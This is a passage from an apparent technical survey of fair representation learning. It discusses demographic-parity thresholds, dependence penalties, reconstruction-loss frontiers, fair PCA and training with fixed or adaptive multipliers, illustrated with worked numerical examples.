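
2π²(1 − π)² ∫ (p₁(z) − p₀(z))² dz

When the encoder outputs a normal distribution for each person, the integral reduces to a sum over pairs of people, with no adversary and no sampling. The integral is 0 only when Z is independent of the sensitive attribute. If Z lay in a region of volume V, Δ* could be at most ½√(V × the integral), but this limit doesn't apply to normal codes because they are unbounded. The penalty also depends on the scale of Z. Doubling every coordinate of an eight-dimensional Z divides the penalty by 256 and leaves Δ* unchanged, although the autoencoder's prior discourages this.

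Liu and colleagues prove that mutual information is at least a constant times this penalty, and they count the penalty's smaller size as an advantage. But the inequality cannot provide a guarantee, because a small penalty is compatible with large mutual information. The support for the method comes from its experiments, in which it reached near-perfect parity with accuracy up to 14.9 per cent better than the best competitor.

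Yamada, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Predictive Fair Representation Learning with Variational Autoencoders*, keep the FairDisCo penalty and add a loss that pulls together the codes of people with the same task label. They warn that some information about S may remain, and that a later model trained on data with few members of one group may amplify it. To counter this, they replicate records from the smaller group. The penalty also depends on group sizes. Its factor 2π²(1 − π)² is 0.125 with equal groups and 0.016 with a 90/10 split, so for the same two distributions and the same multiplier, the penalty is almost eight times smaller with the 90/10 split.

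**Cauchy–Schwarz divergence.** Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, penalise

D = −ln [ (∫ p₀ p₁)² / (∫ p₀² × ∫ p₁²) ]

and estimate it from samples with a kernel. It is 0 only if the densities are the same, and for normal distributions it never exceeds the KL divergence. They infer that it bounds unfairness more tightly. But a smaller number is a tighter bound only if it is still a bound, and D can be tiny when Δ* is large. Suppose half of each group shares an interval of width 0.01, and the other halves occupy two separate intervals of width 1. Δ* is 0.50 and D is 0.020, less than the 0.032 of the example in which Δ* is only 0.10. The experiments, on four tables and one image dataset, improved the parity of a classifier's own predictions, and so do not test later rules on a representation.

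**Equal group means.** The weakest condition requires the average of Z to be the same in both groups, which for a binary S means zero correlation between Z and S. Gupta and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee for nonlinear classifiers. Even a linear score with a cut-off can violate demographic parity. Suppose Z is always 0 in group 0 and is −1 or +1 with equal probability in group 1. The means are equal, but approving everyone above 0.5 accepts half of group 1 and nobody in group 0. Δ* for this Z is 1.

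The next table shows each measure for the example with two normal groups, before and after dividing Z by 10. The division does not change what a user can infer from Z.

| Measure | Value when Δ* = 0.10 | After dividing Z by 10 | Does a small value force a small Δ*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversary's score | 0.10 | 0.10 | yes, it equals Δ* |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | yes |
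| MMD with γ = ½ | 0.11 | 0.025 | no |
| Distance covariance (Shi and colleagues) | 0.0044 | 0.00044 | no |
| FairDisCo penalty | 0.0011 | 0.011 | only if Z is confined |
| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence | 0.032 | 0.032 | no |
| Difference in means | 0.25 | 0.025 | no |

A threshold on any of the last five measures is meaningful only for a particular encoder, scale of Z and set of group sizes. These measures can serve as training penalties, with a separately trained auditor estimating Δ* afterwards. Mutual information can support a numerical guarantee if the user can bound it from above and accept the conservative cap.

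### Setting ε

The data holder can find the upper end of the useful range for ε by training the same encoder without the parity term and estimating its Δ*. Any ε above that value has no effect, as with thresholds of 0.50 or more in the file that recorded who lives north of the river. In a table with many columns, the value may be close to 1, which leaves a very wide range. The gap in the recorded outcomes is then a more useful reference. In Adult, the share of people with high incomes differs by 0.26 between the sexes, and Luo and colleagues chose ε = 0.2 for one demonstration partly because it is below that gap. When the threshold is below the outcome gap, no rule on Z can reproduce the recorded outcomes exactly.

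Sampling error sets the lower end. For a rule that approves about half of each group, the standard error of the measured gap is

½ √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people from each group in the test set. An encoder with no gap at all will often show a gap of up to two standard errors, so a threshold below that is pointless because the test cannot confirm it:

| Test set | Standard error | Smallest sensible ε |
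|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.022 | about 0.045 |
| 10,000 and 5,000 (roughly Adult) | 0.009 | about 0.017 |
| 10,000 and 100 | 0.050 | about 0.10 |

The smaller group contributes most of the error in the measured gap, so adding people from the larger group barely reduces that error. A formal guarantee also requires the measured gap to fall below ε by the width of a confidence interval.

The representation may become useless well before this limit. Luo and colleagues set ε to 0.035 on Adult, with a failure probability of 0.01. Their algorithm has a setting that makes training aim further below the threshold than the final test requires. At low values of this setting, the algorithm returned no solution. At intermediate values, predictions from the representations it found scored 0.59 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance, and at high values they scored 0.50. Adult has tens of thousands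 of census records, so a user with less data will probably have trouble at larger thresholds.

Between the two ends of the range, the choice of ε depends on how the gap would affect people. With ε = 0.10, a later user may approve up to 100 more people per 1,000 in one group than in the other. The data holder can train at several thresholds and compare that harm with the loss of reconstruction accuracy at each.

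### A difference or a ratio

All the thresholds so far limit a difference between approval rates, but regulators and courts often look at a ratio. If an employer selects 5 per cent of one group and 9 per cent of the other, the difference is only 0.04, which meets most thresholds in the literature. The ratio is 5/9, or 0.56, which fails the four-fifths rule, under which the lower rate should be at least 80 per cent of the higher. The ratio also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. For the same employer, the rejection rates of 91 and 95 per cent have a ratio of 0.96.

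The rule comes from the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, under which federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but not as proof of discrimination. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to deprioritise enforcement against disparate impact, but it did not repeal the provisions of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, on which private claims rest. The agencies may have changed the guidelines since then, so employers who rely on the ratio may want to check the current version.

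A cap on the difference gives a ratio only when the approval rate is known. If the higher rate is r, the lower is at least r − ε, so the ratio is at least 1 − ε/r, and four-fifths requires ε ≤ 0.2r:

| Higher approval rate | Largest ε that guarantees four-fifths |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.18 |
| 50 per cent | 0.10 |
| 9 per cent | 0.018 |

A data holder who expects later users to accept few applicants, as in hiring, needs a much lower ε than one who expects them to accept most. At an acceptance rate of 9 per cent, the required ε is close to the smallest value that a test set the size of Adult's can confirm.

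If the approval rate is unknown, no positive cap on Δ* alone guarantees the four-fifths ratio. In the example with two normal groups, Δ* is 0.10, but a rule that approves only people with Z above 1.5 approves 8.5 per cent of group 1 and 5.2 per cent of group 0, a ratio of 0.61. To guarantee four-fifths for every rule, each value of Z must be at least 80 per cent as common in either group as in the other. The cap at every value of Z can guarantee this. With groups of equal size, it keeps the ratio of the two groups' frequencies at each value to at least (1 − κ)/(1 + κ), which is 0.8 when κ is 1/9.

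## How much reconstruction is lost at each threshold

The frontier is the lowest reconstruction loss that any allowed encoder and decoder can reach at each threshold:

F(ε) = inf { L_rec(g, t) : Δ*(t) ≤ ε }

The frontier is the optimal value, at each threshold, of the constrained problem that Gitiaux and Rangwala posed, with the true gap Δ* in place of its estimate. A data holder who knows the frontier can see how much more reconstruction would be lost under a stricter threshold. The frontier can change with the dataset, the loss or the class of encoders.

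### The general shape

The lowest achievable reconstruction loss never rises as the threshold ε grows, because every encoder that meets a threshold of 0.10 also meets one of 0.20. It stays constant once ε exceeds the demographic parity gap of the unconstrained encoder, which already has the lowest loss in the class.

In between, the slope has a meaning. Suppose an encoder with loss F(ε) and gap ε minimises loss + λ × gap over the whole class. No encoder at another threshold ε′ can have a lower total, so F(ε′) + λε′ ≥ F(ε) + λε, or

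F(ε′) ≥ F(ε) − λ(ε′ − ε).

The curve therefore lies on or above a straight line of slope −λ that touches it at ε. Where the curve is smooth, that line is its tangent, so the multiplier λ is the rate at which the loss falls as the allowed gap grows. If λ = 2 at ε = 0.10, raising ε to 0.11 lowers the loss by about 0.02.

When the file records only who lives north of the river, the lowest achievable loss at each threshold ε has a simple formula if the decoder lacks S and the encoder can randomize. An encoder without S does best to reveal the region of a randomly chosen share of people and give everyone else the same blank code. Revealing everyone's region produces a gap of 0.50, so the encoder can reveal a share of 2ε, and the mean squared error is 0.2475 × (1 − 2ε). An encoder with S can adapt the three-code design that gave a loss of 0.125 at exact parity. At ε = 0.10, it moves a tenth of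 group 1 from the ambiguous code b to c, which means north, and a tenth of group 0 from b to a, which means south. Code b then covers 40 per cent of each group, so the loss is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The general formula is (0.5 − ε)/4. Both losses fall linearly to 0 at ε = 0.50.

### A worked example with two features

Consider an example with two groups of equal size and two features. X₁ is normal with variance 1 and has mean −1 in group S = 0 and +1 in group S = 1. X₂ is standard normal and unrelated to S. The encoder outputs one number, Z = cX₁ + sX₂, where c² + s² = 1 and c is between 0 and 1. The decoder is linear, does not take S as input, and is fitted by least squares.

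1. Within each group Z has variance 1, and its means are −c and +c. The rule that separates the groups best accepts everyone with Z above 0, so Δ* = 2Φ(c) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.
2. The threshold therefore requires c ≤ q, where q is the standard normal quantile of (1 + ε)/2.
3. Over both groups X₁ has variance 2 and X₂ has variance 1, a total of 3. Z has variance 1 + c², and its covariances with the features are 2c and s. Least squares explains (4c² + s²)/(1 + c²) = (1 + 3c²)/(1 + c²) of the total.
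4. The loss is the remainder, 2/(1 + c²). It falls as c grows, so the best encoder sets c = q and the frontier is 2/(1 + q²).

| ε | q | Angle between the direction and X₁ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.683 or more | 1 | 0° | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.674 | 48° | 1.375 |
| 0.3 | 0.385 | 67° | 1.741 |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 83° | 1.969 |
| 0 | 0 | 90° | 2.000 |

At ε = 0.683 the encoder keeps X₁ alone, as it would with no constraint. At ε = 0 it keeps X₂ alone, the solution that parity-based fair PCA would find. Exact parity adds 1.000 to the reconstruction loss. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 removes only 0.031 of that, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 removes about 0.20.

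### Why a fixed multiplier misses the middle

This frontier is concave: it gets steeper as ε grows. With φ for the standard normal density, the size of its slope is

2q / ((1 + q²)² φ(q)).

The derivative of this expression's logarithm with respect to q is (1 − q²)² / (q(1 + q²)), which is never negative between 0 and 1. The slope therefore grows from 0 at ε = 0 to 2.07 at ε = 0.683.

On a concave curve, the total loss + λε is lowest at one of the two ends, whatever λ is:

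| ε | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 1.465 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | **2.000** | **2.000** |
| 0.1 | 2.069 | 2.115 | 2.169 |
| 0.3 | 2.041 | 2.181 | 2.341 |
| 0.5 | 1.875 | 2.107 | 2.375 |
| 0.683 | **1.683** | **2.000** | 2.365 |

The encoder with the lowest total loss is the unconstrained one when λ is below about 1.46 and the exact-parity one when λ is above it. Setting λ to 1.58, the slope at ε = 0.3, therefore does not select the encoder at that threshold. At that λ, the encoder at 0.3 has a total loss of 2.21, the highest of any direction, compared with 2.00 at exact parity. For any λ between 0 and 2.07, the unconstrained and exact-parity encoders are both local minima, so the starting direction determines which one gradient training reaches.

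Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an even shorter example, minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε for x between 0 and π/2. The frontier is the quarter circle √(1 − ε²). A fixed weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the constraint, and a weight above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies it at the highest possible loss. More generally, fixed weights reach only those points of a trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, the highest convex curve that nowhere rises above it. Ramirez and colleagues add that a user cannot check in advance whether the curve is convex near ε, because that requires solving the constrained problem there.

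Even when some λ works, finding it takes repeated training. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and a bisection search for the right penalty weight took seven full training runs. On Adult, Song and colleagues started the multipliers of three fairness constraints at 0.1 and doubled each until its constraint held. Each multiplier needed four doublings, and the search took twelve times as much computation as one run that adjusts the multipliers during training.

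A user can recognise a concave stretch of the trade-off curve by sweeping λ, because the trained encoders cluster at a low and a high demographic parity gap, with none in between.

### Mixing two encoders at random

A randomized encoder can fill the gap. For each person, it keeps X₁ with probability p and X₂ otherwise, and Z includes a flag for which variable it kept. The decoder uses the flag to choose the matching linear formula.

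The flag is independent of the group S. The rule with the largest parity gap therefore has a gap of 0.683 among the share p of people whose X₁ is kept and no gap among the rest, so Δ* = 0.683p. The reconstruction loss is 1 for people whose X₁ is kept and 2 for the rest, which averages to p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − p. Setting p = ε/0.683 gives a frontier of 2 − ε/0.683, a straight line from 2 at ε = 0 to 1 at ε = 0.683. At ε = 0.3 the encoder keeps X₁ for 44 per cent of people, and the loss is 1.561 instead of 1.741.

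The mixed encoder has a lower loss than the fixed direction, but it makes more people's group easy to infer, which Δ* does not measure. At ε = 0.3, a user can infer the group of about 21 per cent of people with more than 90 per cent certainty with the mixed encoder, compared with less than 1 per cent of people with the fixed direction. A data holder who also cares about individual exposure may therefore prefer the fixed direction.

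Xu and colleagues take a similar approach when they penalise the largest excess error of any group. The set of projections onto r dimensions is not convex, so they optimise over its convex hull, which contains all weighted averages of projections. They prove that the optimum is itself a projection if a certain matrix has a clear gap between its r-th and next eigenvalues. This guarantee does not hold under a parity constraint. In the two-feature example, the mixture has lower reconstruction loss than any single direction at every threshold between the two extremes.

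### When the constraint and the multiplier agree

Song and colleagues prove that the two formulations agree if the encoder and decoder can be any distributions at all. Their constraints cap the mutual information between Z and S and the KL term of the variational autoencoder, and both caps must be above 0. Under these conditions strong duality holds: the lowest loss under the constraints equals

max over λ ≥ 0 of min over encoders and decoders of [ loss + Σ λᵢ (constraintᵢ − εᵢ) ].

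Their proof checks that the loss is affine in the encoder for a fixed decoder and convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder. It then applies Slater's condition, a standard test for strong duality, which requires convexity in both jointly. The loss does not have that property. The conclusion still holds, because random mixing supplies the missing step:

1. Take the best encoders at two thresholds, choose between them at random for each person, and put a flag in Z.
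2. The flag is independent of S, so the mixture's information about S is the weighted average of the two encoders' values. The same is true of its loss, its KL term and its Δ*.
3. The frontier therefore never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, which makes it convex. At every ε above 0 a convex frontier has a supporting line, and the slope of that line gives the multiplier.

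The argument applies to a cap on Δ* as well as to a cap on information. But the capped and multiplier formulations agree only on the lowest loss, so a multiplier may still fail to select the right encoder. In the two-feature example, the mixed frontier is straight, so every mixture from ε = 0 to 0.683 has the same penalized loss at λ = 1.465, and one of the two endpoints has the lowest penalized loss at any other λ. A fixed λ selects a single threshold only where the frontier is curved.

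The theorem does not cover a given neural network, because a typical encoder network outputs one normal distribution of codes per person, and a mixture of two such encoders usually does not. Averaging the weights of two networks does not produce the mixture either. The fixed directions in the two-feature example have the same limitation on a smaller scale, and their frontier is concave. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their problem is not convex in the network's parameters, although their training worked in experiments. They also note that a network of limited size may be unable to meet a small ε, in which case its frontier starts above 0.

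### The least squared error that parity requires

Optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another with the least movement, gives a lower bound on squared reconstruction error at exact parity. The Wasserstein distance W between two groups is the smallest root-mean-square distance that members of one group must move to reproduce the other group's distribution. The barycentre is the distribution with the lowest average W² to the groups.

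*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) contains a proof that the best prediction of a single number under demographic parity follows the barycentre of the groups' unconstrained predictions. Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, extend this to outputs with any number of dimensions. If the output is the rebuilt record, the result becomes a limit on reconstruction. Suppose Z is independent of S and the decoder lacks S. The rebuilt records then have the same distribution in both groups, and moving each group's true records to any common distribution costs at least as much as moving them to the barycentre. With a share π of people in group 1, the mean squared error is therefore at least

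π(1 − π)W².

For two normal groups with means −1 and +1, W is 2, so the limit is 1 with equal groups and 0.36 with a 90/10 split. For the river file, W² is 0.5 and the limit is 0.125. The encoders described earlier that use S reach all three limits.

Xu and Strohmer explain the optimal encoding as matching. If one group has the values 1 and 4 and the other has 2 and 3, the encoder pairs the two low values and the two high values, then replaces each pair with its average, 1.5 or 3.5. This moves each value by 0.5, whereas pairing 1 with 3 and 4 with 2 would move each value by 1.

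They also describe the path between full release and parity. Let V be the root of the barycentre cost, L the root-mean-square error of the released record, and D the root-mean-square Wasserstein distance between the groups of two randomly drawn people. Then

L ≥ V − D/√2,

with equality when the encoder moves every record the same fraction of the way to the barycentre. The frontier is a straight line in L, and it is flat once the allowed D exceeds √2 V. In squared error it is convex, so partial fairness is cheap. If the encoder keeps a fraction α of the original squared disparity, the squared error is (1 − √α)² of what full parity costs. Halving the disparity costs only 8.6 per cent of the full price. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (2020) sets the constraint on a similar relative scale, from α = 0 for parity to α = 1 for no constraint, and derives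 a lower bound on the error of any estimator that learns from data.

In the two-feature example, this encoder keeps both features and shifts the group means of X₁ from ±1 to ±q, which gives a gap of exactly ε and an error of (1 − q)²:

| ε | One fixed direction | Random choice of X₁ or X₂ | Both features, means shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 1.969 | 1.854 | 0.764 |
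| 0.3 | 1.741 | 1.561 | 0.378 |
| 0.5 | 1.375 | 1.268 | 0.106 |
| 0.683 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

At exact parity, the one-number encoders lose 2.000. Half of that loss comes from the parity constraint and half from keeping only one number. The last column is strictly convex, so a fixed multiplier does work among these shifts, and λ = 1.66 gives ε = 0.3. However, the encoder needs each person's S. A decoder fitted to the shifted records could reduce the error a little further.

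Wasserstein disparity, like MMD, can be tiny when Δ* is 1. The line is the best possible for D, but another encoder may do better under a cap on Δ*. Barycentres are also hard to compute in many dimensions. Xu and Strohmer's practical method matches only the groups' means and covariances, which achieves parity for normal data but can leave other differences that an auditor could use to tell the groups apart.

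### Limits measured in nats

With a log-likelihood loss, the frontier has a simple form if the decoder takes S and the cap applies to mutual information. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2022), in *SoFaiR*, start from the rate–distortion function R(D), the least information about X that a code needs for a reconstruction loss of D. For an encoder without S, subtracting I(X; Z | S), which is H(X | S) − D with the best decoder, gives the least possible leakage at loss D:

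R(D) + D − H(X | S),

as long as R falls by at least one nat per nat of loss, and 0 beyond that point. R is convex, so the frontier is too.

The theorem implies that Z can be fully independent of S over a range of losses below the maximum, H(X | S). In the two-feature example, the encoder can keep information about X₂ without reducing parity. In the river file, an encoder without S must discard everything to reach parity, so parity holds only at the maximum loss. The theorem also explains why compression alone promotes fairness when the decoder has S, because the encoder doesn't need to encode information the decoder already has. In theory, a weight of 1 on I(X; Z) is enough for exact independence.

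When the decoder does not receive S, the best loss follows from a lemma of Zamani and colleagues. They show that for any leakage below I(X; S), some Z leaks exactly that amount about S and determines X when combined with S. Suppose that X determines S, as the columns of a wide table nearly do. Then this Z has I(X; Z) = I(Z; S) + H(X | S), the most any Z can have at that leakage. The best decoder's loss is H(S) − I(Z; S), which falls by one nat for each extra nat of leakage.

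A cap on the gap limits I(Z; S) to at most ε × H(S), so the loss is at least

(1 − ε) × H(S).

An encoder reaches this limit by releasing X itself for a random share ε of people and a parity code for everyone else. With groups of equal size, the loss is 0.69 nats at exact parity and 0.62 at a threshold of 0.10. Both are small compared with the roughly 10 nats that Song and colleagues' representation of Adult held. However, the lemma can use almost twice as many codes as there are distinct records, and training is unlikely to find them. A loss far above (1 − ε) × H(S) therefore reflects the networks and the size of Z more than parity itself. A small loss in nats can also mean a large squared error if the missing information concerns income.

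The cap at every value of Z increases reconstruction error much more than the cap on Δ*. Zamani and colleagues show that, for a small cap κ and an encoder without S, the information that Z can hold about X grows only with κ². In the river file, which meets their condition on the number of values of X, the lowest possible squared error at κ = 0.10 is 0.238, compared with 0.198 under a cap of 0.10 on Δ* and 0.2475 for a constant code.

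### Measured frontiers

Tracing a frontier usually means training one encoder per point. Gitiaux and Rangwala's SoFaiR covers the whole curve with one trained network, which writes each coordinate of Z as a string of bits and hides more of the final bits as the weight on compression rises. Computing 16 points on Adult, with gender as S, took about 38 minutes of processor time, against ten and a half hours for separately trained models. The quality was similar, with a normalised area under the curve (lower is better) of 0.32 for SoFaiR and 0.35 for the separate models. On a dataset of patient records, the separate models did better, scoring 0.56 against SoFaiR's 0.62.

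Because the codes differ only in their hidden bits, Gitiaux and Rangwala could also see what information is lost as the constraint tightens. On Adult, the representation first lost detail about working hours, then about relationship status and type of occupation, and finally about marital status. They measured leakage with five trained auditors, which gives only a lower bound on I(Z; S), so the true leakage may be higher.

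*Fair Representations by Compression* (2021) also reports that an auditor's accuracy falls as the reconstruction loss rises. The results were noisier on real data, probably because the test sets were small (3,256 people for Adult and 617 for Compas, a criminal-justice dataset). A true frontier cannot rise with ε, so any rise in a measured frontier comes from such noise or incomplete training. The data holder can replace each point with the lowest loss found at that threshold or below.

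## Training the encoder to meet the threshold

After choosing a loss and a threshold, a data holder can start with a linear method that runs in under a second. If that method leaves too large a demographic parity gap or loses too much information, the data holder can train a neural encoder, first with a multiplier fixed by hand and then with one that is adjusted during training.

### Fair PCA as a baseline

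*Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) changes PCA so that the projection hides S. The fair PCA of Samadi and colleagues instead balances the groups' reconstruction errors.

Ideally, no function of the projected data would depend on S, but a linear projection cannot always achieve this. Suppose everyone in group 0 is at the origin of a plane and the members of group 1 are spread evenly around a circle centred there. Every projection onto a line sends group 0 to 0 and almost all of group 1 elsewhere, so checking whether the projected value is 0 identifies the group almost perfectly.

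Kleindessner and colleagues therefore require only that no linear function of the projected data correlates with S. With n people, d features centred at 0 and a target of k dimensions, the problem has an exact solution:

1. Subtract group 1's share of the population from each person's S. This gives a vector s of n numbers.
2. Multiply the data matrix X, which has one column per person, by s. The result has one entry per feature.
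3. Find an orthonormal basis R of the directions perpendicular to Xs. There are d − 1 of them.
4. Run ordinary PCA inside that space: compute the k eigenvectors of RᵀXXᵀR with the largest eigenvalues, and put them in the columns of a matrix Λ.
5. Encode each person by projecting x onto the columns of U = RΛ.

The vector Xs equals nπ(1 − π) times the difference between the two groups' means, where π is the share of group 1. Every direction remaining after step 3 is perpendicular to that difference, so the two groups have the same mean after projection. In the example with two features, only X₂ remains.

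If both groups are normal with the same covariance matrix, they differ only in their means, so making the means equal makes the representation fully independent of group membership. Otherwise, much of the dependence can remain. For example, if the projected groups are normal with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the rule that accepts everyone within 1.36 of 0 accepts 83 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second, so Δ* is 0.32.

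A variant of the algorithm addresses this by also approximately matching the covariances. Between steps 3 and 4, it keeps only the directions in which the two groups' variances are most alike, for example half of them. Keeping fewer directions makes the groups more alike but raises the reconstruction loss.

Kleindessner and colleagues compared the methods on 2,261 records from Adult with 97 features, using sex as S and reducing the data to 10 dimensions. They trained three kinds of classifier to predict income from each representation, without any fairness constraint:

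| Method | Variance kept | Gap, linear classifier | Gap, kernel classifier | Gap, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 21.8% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Fair PCA | 19.6% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Fair PCA, half the directions | 12.8% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Lee and colleagues (MMD penalty, looser setting) | 18.9% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Olfat and Aswani (semidefinite program, looser setting) | 15.8% | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

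Fair PCA lost little variance and nearly closed the gap for linear classifiers, but the kernel classifier had the same gap as with ordinary PCA. A data holder with ε = 0.10 who checked only linear rules would pass a representation that violates the threshold. The gap of 0.00 in the third row probably arose because the linear classifier predicted a low income for everyone. Its accuracy was 75.11 per cent, exactly the share of people with low incomes. On a credit dataset, the kernel classifier's gap was again the same for both methods, at 0.12.

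Fair PCA's main advantage over the earlier methods is speed. On synthetic data with 100 features, Olfat and Aswani's method took more than 2,000 seconds and Lee and colleagues' took about 1.3. With 800 features, Lee and colleagues' method took 43 seconds and fair PCA took less than 0.5. Kleindessner and colleagues also ran fair PCA on 202,599 photographs of faces with 6,400 pixels each, a dataset too large for the other methods. The projection made it hard to see who had worn glasses or a beard, but it failed to hide hats and baldness.

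Fair PCA has no setting for ε. Kleindessner and colleagues suggest trading fairness for accuracy by appending the ordinary PCA representation multiplied by a small number. A model with penalised weights can hardly use the shrunken columns, but anyone can multiply them back up, so for any positive factor Δ* is at least that of ordinary PCA. Fair PCA is therefore most useful as a baseline. If a strong auditor finds a gap below ε and the reconstruction loss is acceptable, the data holder can stop there.

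### A multiplier fixed by hand

A neural encoder can remove differences that a projection cannot. The simplest way to train one is to minimise

reconstruction loss + λ × parity term

for a λ chosen beforehand. Three well-known methods do this with different encoders and parity terms.

In the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, the encoder consists of K points in the same space as the data. It assigns a person with features x to prototype k with probability proportional to exp(−d(x, vₖ)), where vₖ is the prototype and d is a weighted squared distance. The decoder reconstructs x as the average of the prototypes, weighted by these probabilities. The parity term is the sum over prototypes of the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities. Training adjusts the prototypes and the feature weights in d. Each group has its own feature weights, so the encoder needs S as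 an input.

If Z is a prototype drawn at random with these probabilities, the parity term equals 2Δ*, so a threshold of 0.10 requires a term of at most 0.20. But the equality fails if the data holder releases the probabilities themselves. For example, with two prototypes, everyone in group 0 might have probabilities (0.5, 0.5), while half of group 1 has (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9). The averages are identical, so the parity term is 0, yet the probabilities identify everyone's group. Zemel and colleagues' own classifier only partly avoids this problem. Its score is a weighted average over the prototypes, so the groups' average scores are equal, but a cut-off on the score can still treat them differently.

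The variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues replaces the prototypes with continuous codes. For each person, the encoder takes X and S and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution. During training, the decoder reconstructs X from S and a code sampled from this distribution. The loss is the sum of the negative log-likelihood, the KL divergence from the prior, and a multiple of the MMD between the groups' codes. The first two terms already favour independence because the prior is the same for both groups. The MMD penalty is meant to remove the information about S that the codes can still carry, particularly when S correlates with a label used in training.

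Computing the MMD exactly requires comparing every pair of people in a training batch. Louizos and colleagues instead compute 500 random cosine functions of each code and take the squared distance between the two groups' averages, which approximates the MMD with much less computation. With more than two groups, they compare each group with the whole population.

Adversarial training uses a second network to measure the dependence. Edwards and Storkey alternate between two steps:

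1. On one batch, update the adversary so that it predicts S from Z more accurately.
2. On the next batch, hold the adversary fixed and update the encoder and decoder to lower the reconstruction loss and the adversary's accuracy together.

Edwards and Storkey found that the main difficulty was balancing the two networks. With a log-loss, the signal that reaches the encoder for each person is proportional to the probability that the adversary gives to the wrong group. The signal is therefore forty times weaker when the adversary gives the right group a probability of 99 per cent than when it gives it 60 per cent. An adversary that has learned nothing gives the encoder no useful direction. They tried skipping the adversary's updates when its accuracy exceeded 90 per cent and the encoder's updates when that accuracy fell below 60 per cent, which sometimes helped. The solution is a fixed point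 of the procedure, but training is not guaranteed to reach it.

Madras and colleagues use the same alternation with the balanced score, which weights groups equally regardless of size. Gradient training needs a smooth function, so the adversary outputs a probability instead of a yes/no guess. They note that this score can be harder to optimise than log-loss. Training with the balanced score gave the most accurate classifiers on Adult for very small gaps, but the improvement was uneven elsewhere, which they attribute to the instability of adversarial training.

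Song and colleagues showed that all three approaches optimise approximately the same objective with different fixed multipliers. A talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, similarly described the prototype method as maximising the information in Z about X and the task's label, minus the information in Z about S.

| Method | Multiplier on the KL term | Multiplier on the parity term | Parity term |
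|---|---|---|---|
| Zemel and colleagues | 0 | parity weight ÷ reconstruction weight | difference in prototype frequencies |
| Louizos and colleagues | 1 | weight of the MMD | MMD |
| Edwards and Storkey | 0 | parity weight ÷ reconstruction weight | adversary's log-likelihood |
| Madras and colleagues | 0 | parity weight ÷ reconstruction weight | adversary's balanced score |

Song and colleagues print the ratio for Edwards and Storkey upside down. In the original paper, α weights reconstruction and β weights dependence.

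Using a fixed multiplier takes a lot of compute because the user has to search for its value. Edwards and Storkey trained each model with 100 random settings on each of five data splits. Madras and colleagues trained seven models at each weight and took the median.

The threshold ε also doesn't help in choosing λ, because for any fixed λ, minimising loss + λ × (parity term − ε) gives the same encoder for every ε. A suitable λ depends on the units of the data. Changing income from thousands of dollars to dollars multiplies that column's squared error by a million, so with a λ that balanced the two terms before, the parity term will have little effect on the encoder. Where the frontier is concave, no λ gives the encoder that the user wants.

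### Multipliers that adjust during training

Song and colleagues let the user set the caps and have training find the multipliers. They limit two quantities, both in nats:

C₁ = the KL term of the variational autoencoder, at most ε₁

C₂ = average of ln p(S | Z) − ln p(S), at most ε₂

Here p(S | Z) is the probability that the adversary gives to the person's true group, and p(S) is that group's share of the population. C₂ is needed because C₁ also counts the information Z holds about X. C₂ underestimates I(Z; S) by the average KL divergence between the true probabilities of S given Z and the adversary's, so the two are equal only if the adversary is perfect. If C₂ is 0.08 nats and this divergence is 0.05 nats, I(Z; S) is 0.13 nats.

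Each round of training has three updates:

1. Adversary: raise C₂ by gradient ascent, by default ten times per round.
2. Encoder and decoder: lower reconstruction loss + λ₁C₁ + λ₂C₂ by gradient descent.
3. Multipliers: add a small step size times (Cᵢ − εᵢ) to each λᵢ.

A multiplier therefore grows while its constraint is violated and shrinks while the constraint holds with slack. It can settle only where the constraint holds with equality or where λᵢ has reached its lower limit. Song and colleagues start both multipliers at 1.0 and keep them between 0.01 and 100.

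The table shows the third update on the example with two normal features, with ε = 0.30 on the parity gap itself and a step size of 2. It assumes that each round finds the best encoder for the current λ. The left half uses the encoder that keeps both features and shifts the group means, and the right half uses the encoder that outputs a single fixed direction, whose frontier is concave.

| Round | λ, means shifted | Gap | λ, single direction | Gap |
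|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.506 | 1.00 | 0.683 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.385 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.327 | 1.17 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 0.308 | 1.93 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 0.302 | 1.33 | 0.683 |

On the left, λ approaches 1.66 and the gap approaches the threshold without any search. On the right, the encoder keeps jumping between no constraint and exact parity, regardless of the number of rounds.

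Song and colleagues cap mutual information, not the parity gap, so a user who starts from ε has to convert it to a cap with the bound that links the two. In Adult, where women make up a third of the sample, a threshold of 0.10 requires a cap of 0.0044 nats. The cap of 0.10 nats that Song and colleagues used allows a Δ* of up to 0.47, even with a perfect adversary.

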